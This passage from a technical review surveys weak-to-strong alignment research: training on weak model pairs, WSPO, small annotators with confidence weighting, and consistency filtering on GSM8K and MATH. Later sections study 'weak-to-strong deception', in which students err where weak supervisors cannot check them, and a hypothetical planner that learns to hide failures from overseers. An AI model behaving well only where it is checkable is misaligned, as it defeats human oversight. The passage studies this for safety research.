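Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the teachers' directions, scaled to length one, and e₁ and e₂ are the parts of those directions at right angles to the truth, which cause the teachers' mistakes. The term (a₁ − a₂) θ* points towards the truth whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The term e₁ − e₂ is harmful only if it reinforces the student's own error, e₀. A small amount of training improves the student if

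(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ (e₀ · e₁ − e₀ · e₂)

The dot products measure how much each teacher's error points in the same direction as the student's. In the example, the left side is 0.279 × 0.345 = 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the right side is usually close to zero, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. The researchers calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition. The theorem also requires suitable training settings, including when to stop.

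The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all three errors are at right angles to each other, the teachers disagree on 44% of inputs, and the stronger one is right on 61% of those. Stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. With unlimited training, the student's direction approaches θ₁ − θ₂, and its accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers.

Real language models learn from similar text, so their errors are unlikely to be random. In the example, if the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, training makes the student worse when the cosine between the student's error and the stronger teacher's exceeds 0.25. But if both teachers' errors point in the same direction as the student's, the condition for improvement holds, because the weaker teacher has more of that error and the subtraction reduces it in the student. Training can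 therefore do harm when the stronger teacher shares an error with the student that the weaker teacher lacks.

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model fluently repeats a common misconception, while a 1-billion-parameter model gives only a muddled answer. If the larger model is better overall, its answers are marked as chosen, including this one, and a student that already tends to repeat the misconception is trained to repeat it more often.

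The theorem also doesn't establish that comparisons are better than imitation. In the example with unrelated errors, a student that imitated only the 70% teacher would also improve at first, reaching about 81.8% at the best stopping point, because combining two models with unrelated errors averages some of them out. If it imitated that teacher completely, it would fall to 70%. Comparing the two teachers has a clear advantage when both are worse than chance. With teachers at 45% and 35%, imitating either one moves the student away from the truth, but the difference between them still points towards it.

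### Later tests

Other research groups have reproduced the basic effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers to 7,473 GSM8K problems from three pairs of smaller, weaker models. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 72.5 to 73.3 with a Llama pair, 74.7 with a Qwen pair and 77.2 with a DeepSeek pair. Tülu3-8B also improved with all three pairs.

Combining pairs by training on two datasets in sequence left Qwen3-8B at 71.0, worse than without training. Training on a mix of all three datasets gave 74.9, less than training on the DeepSeek pair alone. Training a separate small set of added weights on each pair and then merging the sets gave 79.3. Different pairs seem to teach partly different things, which can interfere with each other during joint training.

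Results were weaker when the student had to search for information in several steps. DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97% to 83%, so the researchers switched to ORPO, a preference method that also imitates the chosen answers. Across four pairs of models, the average score rose 0.2 to 3.0 points from 50.7. Training the student only to imitate the Qwen pair's chosen answers made it worse.

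Some pairs failed. Pairing the 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of ZeroSearch, a family of search models, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Sun and colleagues suggest this happened because the two versions trained in simulated environments of different difficulty, so they differed in more than quality. The drop could also be due to chance, since MuSiQue scores varied by three points or more between random seeds in their other experiments. But the researchers saw a similar failure with SSRL, a related training method.

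Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the test to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They trained Nemotron-8B on maths problems with answers from two small models in the s1 family, always preferring the 7-billion-parameter model's answer to the 3-billion one's. For comparison, they also trained it on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, preferring correct answers to incorrect ones. DPO on either dataset produced similar gains in maths. SFT on the chosen answers helped when DeepSeek-R1 had written them and hurt when the 7-billion-parameter s1 model had.

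They then kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected answers and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. The student's maths scores barely changed, but its science and programming scores kept rising, even though all the training problems were in maths. This only partly agrees with the levelling off that Geng and colleagues observed. When a larger gap stops helping may depend on the task and on how good the student already is at it.

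These experiments used students with about eight billion parameters or fewer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also reports experiments on models of at most eight billion, and predicts that its theoretical results will hold at larger scales. So it is still unknown whether weak pairs can improve a model much stronger than the ones that wrote them.

### Benchmark gains and latent knowledge

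The GSM8K result suggests that weak pairs can elicit an ability the student already had. Neither Llama model solved more than 75.7% of the problems, yet the student trained on their answers solved 81.5%. But the gain could have come from better habits rather than a greater tendency to report what it knew.

Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen pairs and found that the larger model was sometimes right where the smaller one was wrong. In other pairs it gave more detail, or explained its reasoning where the smaller model gave only an answer. The rejected answers were also longer on average, perhaps because small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A student that learns to show its working and avoid repetition may well solve more problems. That is a form of elicitation, but a supervisor can recognise these habits without knowing the correct answer.

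Lee and colleagues tested how much the benefit of preference training depends on whether the final answers are correct. Nemotron-4B wrote all the answers to 3,500 maths problems, and the researchers used them to build four datasets, one for each combination of correct or incorrect chosen and rejected answers. Training Nemotron-8B on any of the four raised its average on the maths benchmarks, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but even preferring incorrect answers to correct ones helped.

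Gains of one or two points on a maths benchmark are therefore poor evidence that a student has learned to favour true answers. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so it is unclear what consistent difference in reasoning a student could learn from the reversed pairs. Some of the improvement may come from preference training on this kind of text, regardless of the labels. But in the earlier experiments with headings and with Llama's own answers, reversed pairs did make the student worse on the measure tested.

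Known answers also affected the experiments in ways other than through the training data. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and dataset sizes, and kept the version that performed best. They found that pairs from the largest Qwen models were harmful by seeing benchmark scores fall. A developer could not make either judgment this way on a task that nobody can check.

In the SmartVault example, benchmarks with known answers are the easy cases, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same reply. Suppose a larger planning model protects the diamond more often than a smaller one, but also hides its failures better. Preferring all the larger model's plans would reward both tendencies. Scores on cases that people can check would rise as the student's plans improved, but people couldn't tell from those scores whether the student had also become better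 at hiding thefts. A stronger test would use a source that is better on average but makes a known, convincing mistake more often than its weaker partner, and measure whether the student learns to make that mistake.

### Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization

In Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO), a related method, Zhu and colleagues compare the same small model before and after alignment, the training that adapts it to people's preferences. They measure how alignment changes the model's probability for each answer, and train a larger model to make a corresponding change.

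Optimising the larger model for the small model's implicit reward, which is high where alignment made an answer more likely, gives the target

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · [w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)]^(1/γ)

Here π₀ and π are the large model before and after training, and w₀ and w are the small model before and after alignment. The setting γ controls how strongly the large model follows the small model's change. To approach this target, training minimises the average of

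(1 / |y|) · ( γ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − log[w(y | x) / w₀(y | x)] )²

where |y| is the length of the answer. The loss is smallest when the large model's change in log-probability, multiplied by γ, equals the small model's. It leaves out the constant that makes the target probabilities add up to one, so it can only approximate the target. Training the large model needs just one answer per prompt, and even answers marked as rejected in a preference dataset can be used. The comparisons enter earlier, when DPO or another method aligns the small model.

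As with pairs of weak answers, the subtraction removes what the two sources have in common. If the small model is bad at arithmetic both before and after alignment, its low probability for a correct sum appears in both w and w₀ and largely cancels. The large model can then learn the change in behaviour without copying the small model's weakness at arithmetic, though any error that alignment introduced remains in the difference.

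Setting γ below 1 can magnify both useful changes and errors. If alignment doubled the small model's probability for an answer, the large model's target with γ at 1 is double its own original probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. With γ at 0.5 the factor is four, and with γ at 0.1 it is 1,024. An unwanted increase of 20% becomes a factor of about six when γ is 0.1. Zhu and colleagues used 0.1 in an experiment on dialogue and found that values below 1 worked better than higher ones.

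In their main experiment, the small model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 and the large one had 7 billion parameters. The researchers aligned the small model with DPO on UltraFeedback and, for comparison, also applied DPO directly to the large model. Both benchmarks below report win rates in per cent, as judged by language models, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
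|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | None | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | DPO | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DPO | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | WSPO | 47.0 | 49.6 |

The small model gained 1.6 points on Arena-Hard, which the method turned into a 9.9-point gain for the large one. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had not improved after DPO could raise the large model's score to 45.0. The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised finetuning. It raised that model's Arena-Hard score from 5.3 to 29.0, while direct DPO raised it to 10.7.

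Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the effect grows in the larger model, though they suggest small models lack the capacity to benefit fully from alignment. Equal changes in win rate don't mean equal changes in behaviour, since a model that wins 2% of its comparisons may need a large improvement to win 4%. Because γ sets how far the large model moves, some of its advantage over direct DPO may come from stronger optimisation.

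The small model's preferences came originally from GPT-4, which produced UltraFeedback's ratings, so the small model passed on a compressed version of a stronger model's judgements. The models that then evaluated the result may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

The larger model's scores on tests with fixed answers hardly changed, except on TruthfulQA. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, went from 69.9 to 69.4, and its GSM8K accuracy stayed at 77.9%. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 41.0 to 47.0. This result is the most relevant to latent knowledge, because a model may know that a popular belief is false and still repeat it. But the researchers did not test whether the improvement came from the small model's change in probabilities or from further training on UltraFeedback's answers, and they did not design the loss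 with honesty in mind.

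## Small language models as preference annotators

Geng and colleagues ranked answers by which model had written them. A developer can also train a small model on a limited number of human comparisons, then have it judge each pair of answers. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) used the 125-million-parameter model OPT-125M to label training data for student models up to about a hundred times its size.

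They took about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which crowd workers picked the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. They kept the human labels for one part and hid them for the rest. The experiment had three steps:

1. Finetune the small model on the chosen replies in the labelled part, then train it with DPO on the labelled pairs.
2. Compute the small model's implicit reward for both replies in each unlabelled pair, and mark the higher one as chosen.
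3. Finetune the student on the replies marked as chosen, then train it with DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

For comparison, Tao and Li trained an identical student on the same pairs with the original human labels. They scored the students' new replies with a gold reward model, a larger model whose scores stand in for true quality.

| Source of the labels | OPT-1.3B as student | Mistral-7B as student |
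|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Without finetuning, OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2. Over five other random splits of the data, it averaged 4.81 when trained on OPT-125M's labels and 4.67 when trained on human labels. The reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14 correspond to standard deviations of about 0.35, so the difference is small compared with the variation between splits. GPT-4 also compared the two versions of each of five students on 100 prompts and preferred each version about half the time. By these measures, the results support the claim that the small model's labels were as good as human ones, but not that they were better.

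Larger annotators made little difference. OPT-1.3B reached nearly the same gold reward whether its labels came from OPT-125M, another OPT-1.3B or Llama-3-8B. GPT-4's labels were sometimes worse than OPT-125M's, but GPT-4 was only given a written prompt, while the other annotators were trained on the crowd workers' choices. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) measured annotators' accuracy directly in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, and found that they agreed with human labels on 62.5% of pairs at half a billion parameters and 65.7% at seven billion.

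The small annotator and one fourteen times larger differ by only 3.2 points, which leaves almost no gap for a strong student to recover. Choosing between these replies may require little knowledge, or the human labels may be too noisy to reveal what the larger model knows. Either way, success on this task is weak evidence that a small supervisor can elicit knowledge it lacks.

### Disagreements with human labels

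OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out how much the disagreements mattered, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the pairs where the labels agreed and the pairs where they disagreed. They then repeated the experiment with human labels, flipping 39.4% of them at random to give the same rate of agreement. The gold rewards were:

| Training pairs | OPT-125M's labels | Randomly flipped human labels |
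|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that agree with people | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that disagree with people | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Random flips did more damage than the small model's errors, although the theory of noisy comparisons treats random errors as less dangerous. That theory describes what happens as data accumulate, but in a finite dataset it also matters which pairs are mislabeled. Random flips affect clear and close pairs equally, while OPT-125M mostly disagreed with people about close ones. When they agreed, the chosen reply's gold reward was 2.27 higher on average than the rejected reply's. When they disagreed, the gold reward of OPT-125M's choice was only 0.36 lower than that of the reply people chose, and the gold reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of cases.

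GPT-4 also had difficulty choosing between the options in disputed pairs. Tao and Li showed it 100 agreed pairs and 100 disputed pairs, ten times each. On average, it gave its more common answer for a pair 84% of the time on agreed pairs and 66% on disputed ones. Choosing at random would give an average of 62%.

It is harder to explain why the disputed labels alone raised the student's gold reward from about 2.2 to 4.0, even though the gold reward model slightly favoured the rejected replies. OPT-125M's choices may have followed a pattern that the gold reward model also favours. In one disputed pair, a user asks which vegetables have the most health benefits. The human label favours a reply that asks for clarification, while OPT-125M chose one that names kale and broccoli. The gold reward model scored the direct answer 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. If OPT-125M consistently chose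 direct answers, DPO could have amplified this tendency, as it did with bold headings. Tao and Li did not test this explanation.

### Weighting pairs by the annotator's confidence

Small annotators make most of their errors on close pairs, so a developer can give those pairs less influence, as Afzali and colleagues do in Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). They turn the small model into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score, then training the model on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. This annotator agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time, averaged over two models and three datasets, compared with 54.9% for annotators trained by Tao and Li's method.

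The annotator scores both replies in each unlabelled pair. The reply with the higher score becomes the chosen one, y⁺, and the difference between the scores sets the weight of the pair:

C = 2 · [σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)) − 0.5]

L = average of C · ℓ(y⁺, y⁻)

Here s is the annotator's score and ℓ is the student's usual preference loss. The method is called CW-DPO when ℓ is DPO's loss. A pair with equal scores gets a weight of 0. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.05, a difference of 1 gives 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

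The sigmoid term is the annotator's estimate of the probability that its label is correct. If the estimate is calibrated, meaning that labels with an estimated probability of 90% are correct 90% of the time, a label with probability e of being wrong gets a weight of 1 − 2e. This is the factor by which random flips at that rate shrink a majority, so each pair's influence matches how informative its label is. The paper describes the score as well calibrated, but its argument shows only that the weight lies between 0 and 1.

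CW-DPO uses the annotator's confidence to weight each pair, whereas OpenAI's reward-model students learn to match their supervisor's probabilities. If the annotator gives a reply a 60% chance of being better, the pair has a weight of only 0.2, but the loss keeps falling as the student grows more certain that the reply is better. The student therefore learns little from doubtful labels, but on confident ones it can become more certain than the annotator, even when the label is wrong.

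Afzali and colleagues developed the method after a pilot that kept only the highest-confidence pairs. They measured how often a gold reward model scored the trained student's reply above that of a version with only supervised finetuning, so 50% means no improvement. Training on the most confident 30% of pairs instead of all of them raised this rate from 66.7% to 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Students trained on human labels for all the pairs scored 65.7% and 60.4%.

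The pilot doesn't show that the small model's confident labels were better than human labels on the same pairs. A student may learn more from clear pairs, whoever labels them. Training another student on human labels for the same confident pairs would test this, but Afzali and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Results with 20% and 30% of the human labels

The paper claims that its method outperforms training on all the human labels when it uses 30% of them and, in a separate experiment, when it uses 20%. For the 30% result, the annotator learned from 30% of the human comparisons and labelled the other 70%. One student trained on that 70% with CW-DPO, and another, for comparison, trained on the whole dataset with human labels and ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of replies that the gold reward model scored above those of the SFT version. The TL;DR dataset consists of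 Reddit posts with summaries.

| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both parts | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-DPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was OPT-1.3B on both parts of HH-RLHF, the combination the paper uses in its opening figure to illustrate the method's advantage.

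The abstract's claim about 20% comes from an experiment on HH-RLHF that varied how much of the data had human labels. With 20% labelled, CW-DPO scored 70.3%, which is 0.6 points higher than the 69.7% for DPO on all the human labels.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and results for apparently identical setups vary by much more than 0.6 points. When trained on human labels for 70% of HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B scores 71.5% in one table and 64.4% in another, and Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1% and 61.8%. The gains are more convincing as a pattern across many datasets and models than in any single comparison.

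The paper reports a 5% average relative improvement over human labels for the 13- and 14-billion-parameter students. In absolute terms, the average rose 3.3 percentage points, from 65.8% to 69.1%. On HH-RLHF, the advantage over human labels shrank from 9.9 points for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.8 points for one with 14 billion. Afzali and colleagues caution that larger models have stronger SFT baselines, which leave less room to improve.

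The same caution applies to comparisons between labels. The students trained on human labels first imitated replies people had chosen, while the others first imitated replies the annotator had chosen. If the researchers compared each student with its own SFT version, a student that had imitated worse replies would have had an easier baseline to beat.

### What agreement with a judge shows

The gold reward models also learned from preference data and may share the annotators' biases. If both rate direct answers above clarifying questions, a student trained on the annotator's labels can outscore one trained on human labels without being more useful. GPT-4 is a partly independent check. It also usually favoured confidence weighting in Afzali and colleagues' experiments, but it may be biased towards certain styles as well.

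An unintended test in the same paper suggests that the gold reward depends only loosely on agreement with people. Afzali and colleagues' versions of Tao and Li's annotators agreed with the human labels on both parts of HH-RLHF barely more often than chance, 52.1% of the time for OPT-125M and 52.6% for the half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yet the OPT-13B student scored 56.7% when trained on the annotator's labels and 56.9% when trained on human labels, while the Qwen2.5-14B student scored 81.4% and 78.8%. The annotators may have followed a consistent pattern that the gold reward model scored highly, or preference training may have improved the students' scores in ways that depended little on the labels.

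This also explains how Tao and Li could reach a more optimistic conclusion than Burns and colleagues. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student's reward model agreed with human choices, while Tao and Li measured the quality of the replies a student wrote. Tao and Li argue that agreement is a questionable measure because human preferences are noisy. The objection is fair, but replacing human labels with another model's score doesn't show whether the student reports what it knows.

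Suppose an annotator can't tell a safe dose of a medicine from a dangerous one, so it labels replies about doses by how fluent they are. The student may know the right dose from pretraining. A judge that doesn't know the dose will also reward fluency, while one that does can detect whether the student learned to state the dose or to sound fluent. Even a knowledgeable judge's average score over ordinary conversations would be a poor measure of these few replies. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would use questions with known answers on which the annotator does no better than chance.

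### Confidence for the wrong reasons

Weighting helps when the annotator is confident because one reply is clearly better, but the score difference reflects bias as well as quality. Suppose two replies sound equally confident and one is better by 0.2. An annotator that measures quality correctly gives the pair a weight of 0.10. In another pair, the worse reply is again 0.2 behind, but its persuasive tone adds 3 to its score. The annotator now prefers the worse reply by 2.8 and gives the pair a weight of 0.89, so the wrong label has almost nine times the influence of the correct one.

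Afzali and colleagues give examples where the annotator confidently disagrees with people. In one, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes. The annotator prefers, with 99.99% confidence, a reply that tells the user to download something from the browser over one that gives a web address for it. Neither reply addresses the request, so it is hard to see what justifies such certainty.

The researchers also tested annotators whose own training labels were skewed or wrong. When 80% of those labels concerned helpfulness and 20% harmlessness, the student's harmlessness score was 4.4 points lower than with an equal mix. In another test, they added examples that marked harmful replies as preferred. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting and from 70.1% to 62.2% without it. Weighting made this drop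 smaller but couldn't prevent it, because an annotator can be as confident about a pattern it learned from bad labels as about any other.

Confidence was least useful on replies unlike those in the annotator's training data. In online training, a student writes new replies as it learns and the annotator labels them. Qwen2.5-3B scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on TL;DR this way, compared with 61.3% and 56.6% when it trained on the original pairs. On TL;DR, the judge preferred the SFT version to the online-trained one more often than not. With a different reward model of about the same size, online training reached 85.3% and 66.9%, so the annotator's size alone can't explain the failure. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the student's new replies and the fixed dataset. The same problem made the robots' learned rewards unreliable once a policy began to optimise them.

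### Errors concentrated where the weak model is ignorant

In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) use the term "weak-to-strong deception" for a student that behaves well in areas its weak supervisor knows and badly in areas it doesn't. Such a student can still look good on average. They studied this under conflicting training goals, where a weak model taught the student to prefer harmless replies while another source of training pushed it in a different direction.

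Their experiments on reward models used 4,000 pairs to train the weak model, 4,000 for it to label and 4,000 for testing, with GPT-2 and OPT models. They compared a reference student, trained only on the weak model's labels, with a student that also faced the conflicting goal. The pairs that the reference student ranked correctly and the other student ranked wrongly are what they call the conflict tax. The deception score measures how much of it falls in the weak model's area of ignorance:

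deception score = (conflict tax on pairs the strong model knows and the weak model doesn't) / (total conflict tax)

A model counts as knowing a pair if, after training on correct labels, it gives the right ranking a probability above 0.75. Yang and colleagues argue that errors should appear first on pairs neither model knows, and last on pairs only the strong model knows, because the weak model can't detect errors there.

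They found this kind of error in almost all their experiments, including those that trained Mistral and Llama models directly on preferences. The deception score rose as the capability gap between the weak and strong models grew. Part of that rise could occur because a stronger student knows more pairs that the weak model doesn't, so a larger share of its errors would fall on those pairs even if errors were spread evenly. If those pairs grew from 20% to 40% of the test set, evenly spread errors would double the score.

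The word "deception" suggests intent, but the training loss can produce this pattern without any. In the version with an explicit conflict, whenever the student preferred the harmful reply, the researchers added a loss with weight α = 0.5 that rewarded it for doing so. Suppose the weak model gives the harmless reply a probability w, and the student currently gives it less than one half. While the student stays on that side, its loss is lowest at

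p = w / (1 + α) = w / 1.5

This is below one half only if w is below 0.75. With a weak label of 0.9, the student therefore returns to preferring the harmless reply, but with a label of 0.6 it settles at 0.4 and still prefers the harmful one. The student goes wrong where the weak model is unsure because the supervision there is too weak to outweigh the other goal. In these experiments, 0.75 also happens to be the threshold for counting a pair as known, although Yang and colleagues report similar patterns at other thresholds. The calculation treats each pair separately, but in a real student the pairs affect one another.

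A more realistic version added 4,000 human comparisons about helpfulness instead of rewarding harmful choices. This design doesn't tie the pressure directly to the student's mistakes, so finding the same pattern is stronger evidence. The underlying weakness is similar, since uncertain labels do little to counteract whatever else the student is learning.

Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by bootstrapping with an intermediate model, which reduced the deception score somewhat but left much of the problem. Confidence weighting might make it worse. It gives almost no weight to pairs the annotator is unsure about, so the student copies fewer guesses but also gets almost no supervision on those pairs to counter a conflicting goal.

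### Student variance as a warning sign

Osooli, Batool and colleagues looked for a way to predict such errors (*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, 2026). Their weak model was a Llama with three billion parameters, and their student was a Llama with eight billion. They took 15,000 harmlessness pairs from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and split them equally between training the weak model, training the student on its labels, and testing. They trained each model with either supervised finetuning on chosen replies or reinforcement learning with a reward model, which gave four combinations per dataset.

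A model's confidence in the correct reply is the sigmoid of that reply's average log-probability per token minus the incorrect reply's. An error counts as blind-spot deception if the student's confidence in the correct reply is below 0.25 while the weak model's is between 0.25 and 0.75. The score is the share of the student's errors that qualify.

The best predictor was the variance of the student's confidence, which measures how spread out it is. Across the eight combinations, its rank correlation with blind-spot deception was 0.929, where 1 would mean that both ranked the combinations identically. Without the most extreme combination, the correlation was 0.893. The table's correlations between student and weak model are calculated from the variances and covariances in the paper. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

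| Dataset | Weak model's training | Student's training | Student's variance | Correlation with weak model | Blind-spot share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.014 | 0.93 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 0.016 | 0.87 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 0.014 | 0.75 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 0.088 | 0.48 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.025 | 0.95 | 2.3% |
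| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 0.041 | 0.52 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 0.025 | 0.56 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 0.050 | 0.89 | 7.3% |

Some of this relationship follows from the definition, because a student can be confidently wrong only if its confidence is far from 0.5. Even if the student were guessing, with confidence that followed a bell curve centred on 0.5, a variance of 0.014 would put about 2% of pairs below 0.25, and a variance of 0.088 would put about 20% there.

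On HH-RLHF, the combination with the highest variance, reinforcement learning at both stages, did not have the most blind-spot errors. Osooli and colleagues conclude that it also matters where the weak model is uncertain. The correlations help explain the result. The student's confidence closely followed the weak model's, so the student inherited many of its confident errors from the weak model, and blind-spot deception excludes shared errors by design. A broader measure that includes them put this combination first, at 30.0% of errors against 23.8% for the combination with a finetuned weak model.

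The students were also close to chance, preferring the correct reply in 44% to 53% of test pairs, so these results provide little evidence about a student that is competent in general but fails where its supervisor is ignorant. Osooli and colleagues describe the correlations as exploratory because the data come from eight combinations and a single family of models. They did not test whether reducing variance reduces the errors.

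Variance is attractive as a warning sign because a developer can measure it without human labels. But a student that had learned the right answers for pairs its weak supervisor can't judge would also be confident where the supervisor was unsure, and its variance could be just as high. A developer would need trusted labels for those pairs to tell whether that confidence was justified.

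## Preference optimisation after imitating a weak teacher: two conflicting results

Geng and colleagues' student had learned from strong demonstrations before it saw any weak pairs. A developer whose only teacher is weak has to use that teacher for the first stage too. By imitating the teacher's solutions, the student picks up some of the teacher's mistakes, which preference training then has to undo. Two research groups tested this sequence. One found that preference optimisation raised accuracy by up to 8.5 percentage points, and the other that it added little or nothing.

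### Keeping only the answers that two models share

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), Yang, Ma and Liu obtained the positive result. (This is a different Yang from the one who led the deception experiments.) Their student was Llama 2 70B, and its teacher was Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B. They trained each teacher on correct solutions to half of the training problems in GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). The teacher then attempted the other half, 7,000 problems for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH, and the student received its solutions without being told which were right. The ceilings were the scores of a student trained on correct solutions to the same problems, 72.0% on GSM8K and 17.8% on MATH.

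Finetuning the student on all of the teacher's solutions worked badly. With Gemma as the teacher, the student scored 29.0% on GSM8K, not far above Gemma's own 25.2%, and 10.0% on MATH, below Gemma's 11.6%. Without finetuning, the same student solved 56.5% of the GSM8K problems when its prompt included four of Gemma's solutions as examples. Finetuning on 7,000 flawed solutions therefore left much of the student's existing ability unused.

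The first stage of the method therefore uses the prompted student to check the teacher. Both models answer each training problem, and the researchers keep the problem only if the two final answers match. Two flawed solutions to a numerical problem seldom end in the same wrong number, so a match is good evidence that the answer is correct. On GSM8K, between 88% and 92% of the kept answers were correct. The reasoning was less reliable. GPT-4o found no errors in 73% to 80% of the kept solutions it checked.

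The student then learns from the kept solutions, both its own and the teacher's. For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues applied the filter a second time. They finetuned one copy of the student on the teacher's kept solutions and another on the student's own, had both copies answer all the problems again, and kept the new answers that matched.

The filter helped much less on MATH. The student agreed with Gemma on only 448 of the 6,000 problems and with Mistral on 584. The researchers considered this too little data, so they added random solutions on which the models had disagreed. Only about 31% of the answers in the resulting set were correct with Gemma as the teacher and 25% with Mistral, compared with 46% with Llama 2 7B.

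### Pairs decided by the student's own vote

In the second stage, the student answers each training problem ten times. If at least six of the ten solutions reach the same final answer, the method treats that answer as correct. Otherwise it drops the problem. The teacher's original solution then goes into the pair in one of two ways:

- If the teacher reached a different answer, its solution is the rejected one, and the chosen one is a random solution from the student's majority.
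- If the teacher reached the majority answer, its solution is the chosen one, and the rejected one is a random solution from the student's minority.

In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher's answer was 15, which omits the doubling, while the student's majority answer was 25. The resulting pair trains the student against a mistake it might otherwise have imitated.

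The researchers trained models on these pairs with DPO and, separately, with ORPO, the preference method that also trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Test and teacher | Teacher | Student imitating everything | Student after the first stage | Then DPO | Then ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
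| GSM8K, Gemma 2B | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 | 63.9 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| MATH, Llama 2 7B | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH, Gemma 2B | 11.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

On GSM8K, the best students of the three teachers recover 90%, 84% and 102% of the performance gap (performance gap recovered, PGR). PGR can exceed 100% here because the ceiling model was trained only to imitate correct solutions, with no preference training.

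Most of the improvement over imitating everything came from the first stage. With Gemma, filtering added 27 points and DPO another 8.5. The untrained student already reached 56.5% when prompted with Gemma's solutions, so the first stage mostly preserved that ability in the finetuned model.

DPO lowered accuracy on MATH with all three teachers, while ORPO raised it with all three. The test has 500 problems, so the standard error of a score near 15% is about 1.6 points, and none of these six changes is convincing by itself. Yang and colleagues also tried three values of ORPO's main setting and mention no similar search for DPO. They cite earlier findings that DPO can do badly on MATH because its loss lacks regularisation. Poor labels are another likely cause, because a student that solves 14% of the problems will often settle on a wrong answer, which the method then marks as chosen.

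DPO needed the teacher's solutions to improve the student's accuracy. When both the chosen and the rejected solution came from the student's own samples, DPO left accuracy on GSM8K at 62.4%, no better than before. Such pairs only train the student to prefer the answers it already gives most often, whereas adding the teacher's solutions gives it mistakes to move away from.

The researchers also tried a newer student, Llama 3 70B. On GSM8K and MATH, prompting alone brought out most of what it could do, and finetuning helped little or did harm, so they moved to OlympicArena, a set of very difficult questions from several sciences. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student scored 12.5% after imitating all of the teacher's answers, 11.8% after the first stage and 15.7% after preference training. The gain from 12.5% to 15.7% amounts to ten questions on a test of 313.

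### When the weak model also judges the pairs

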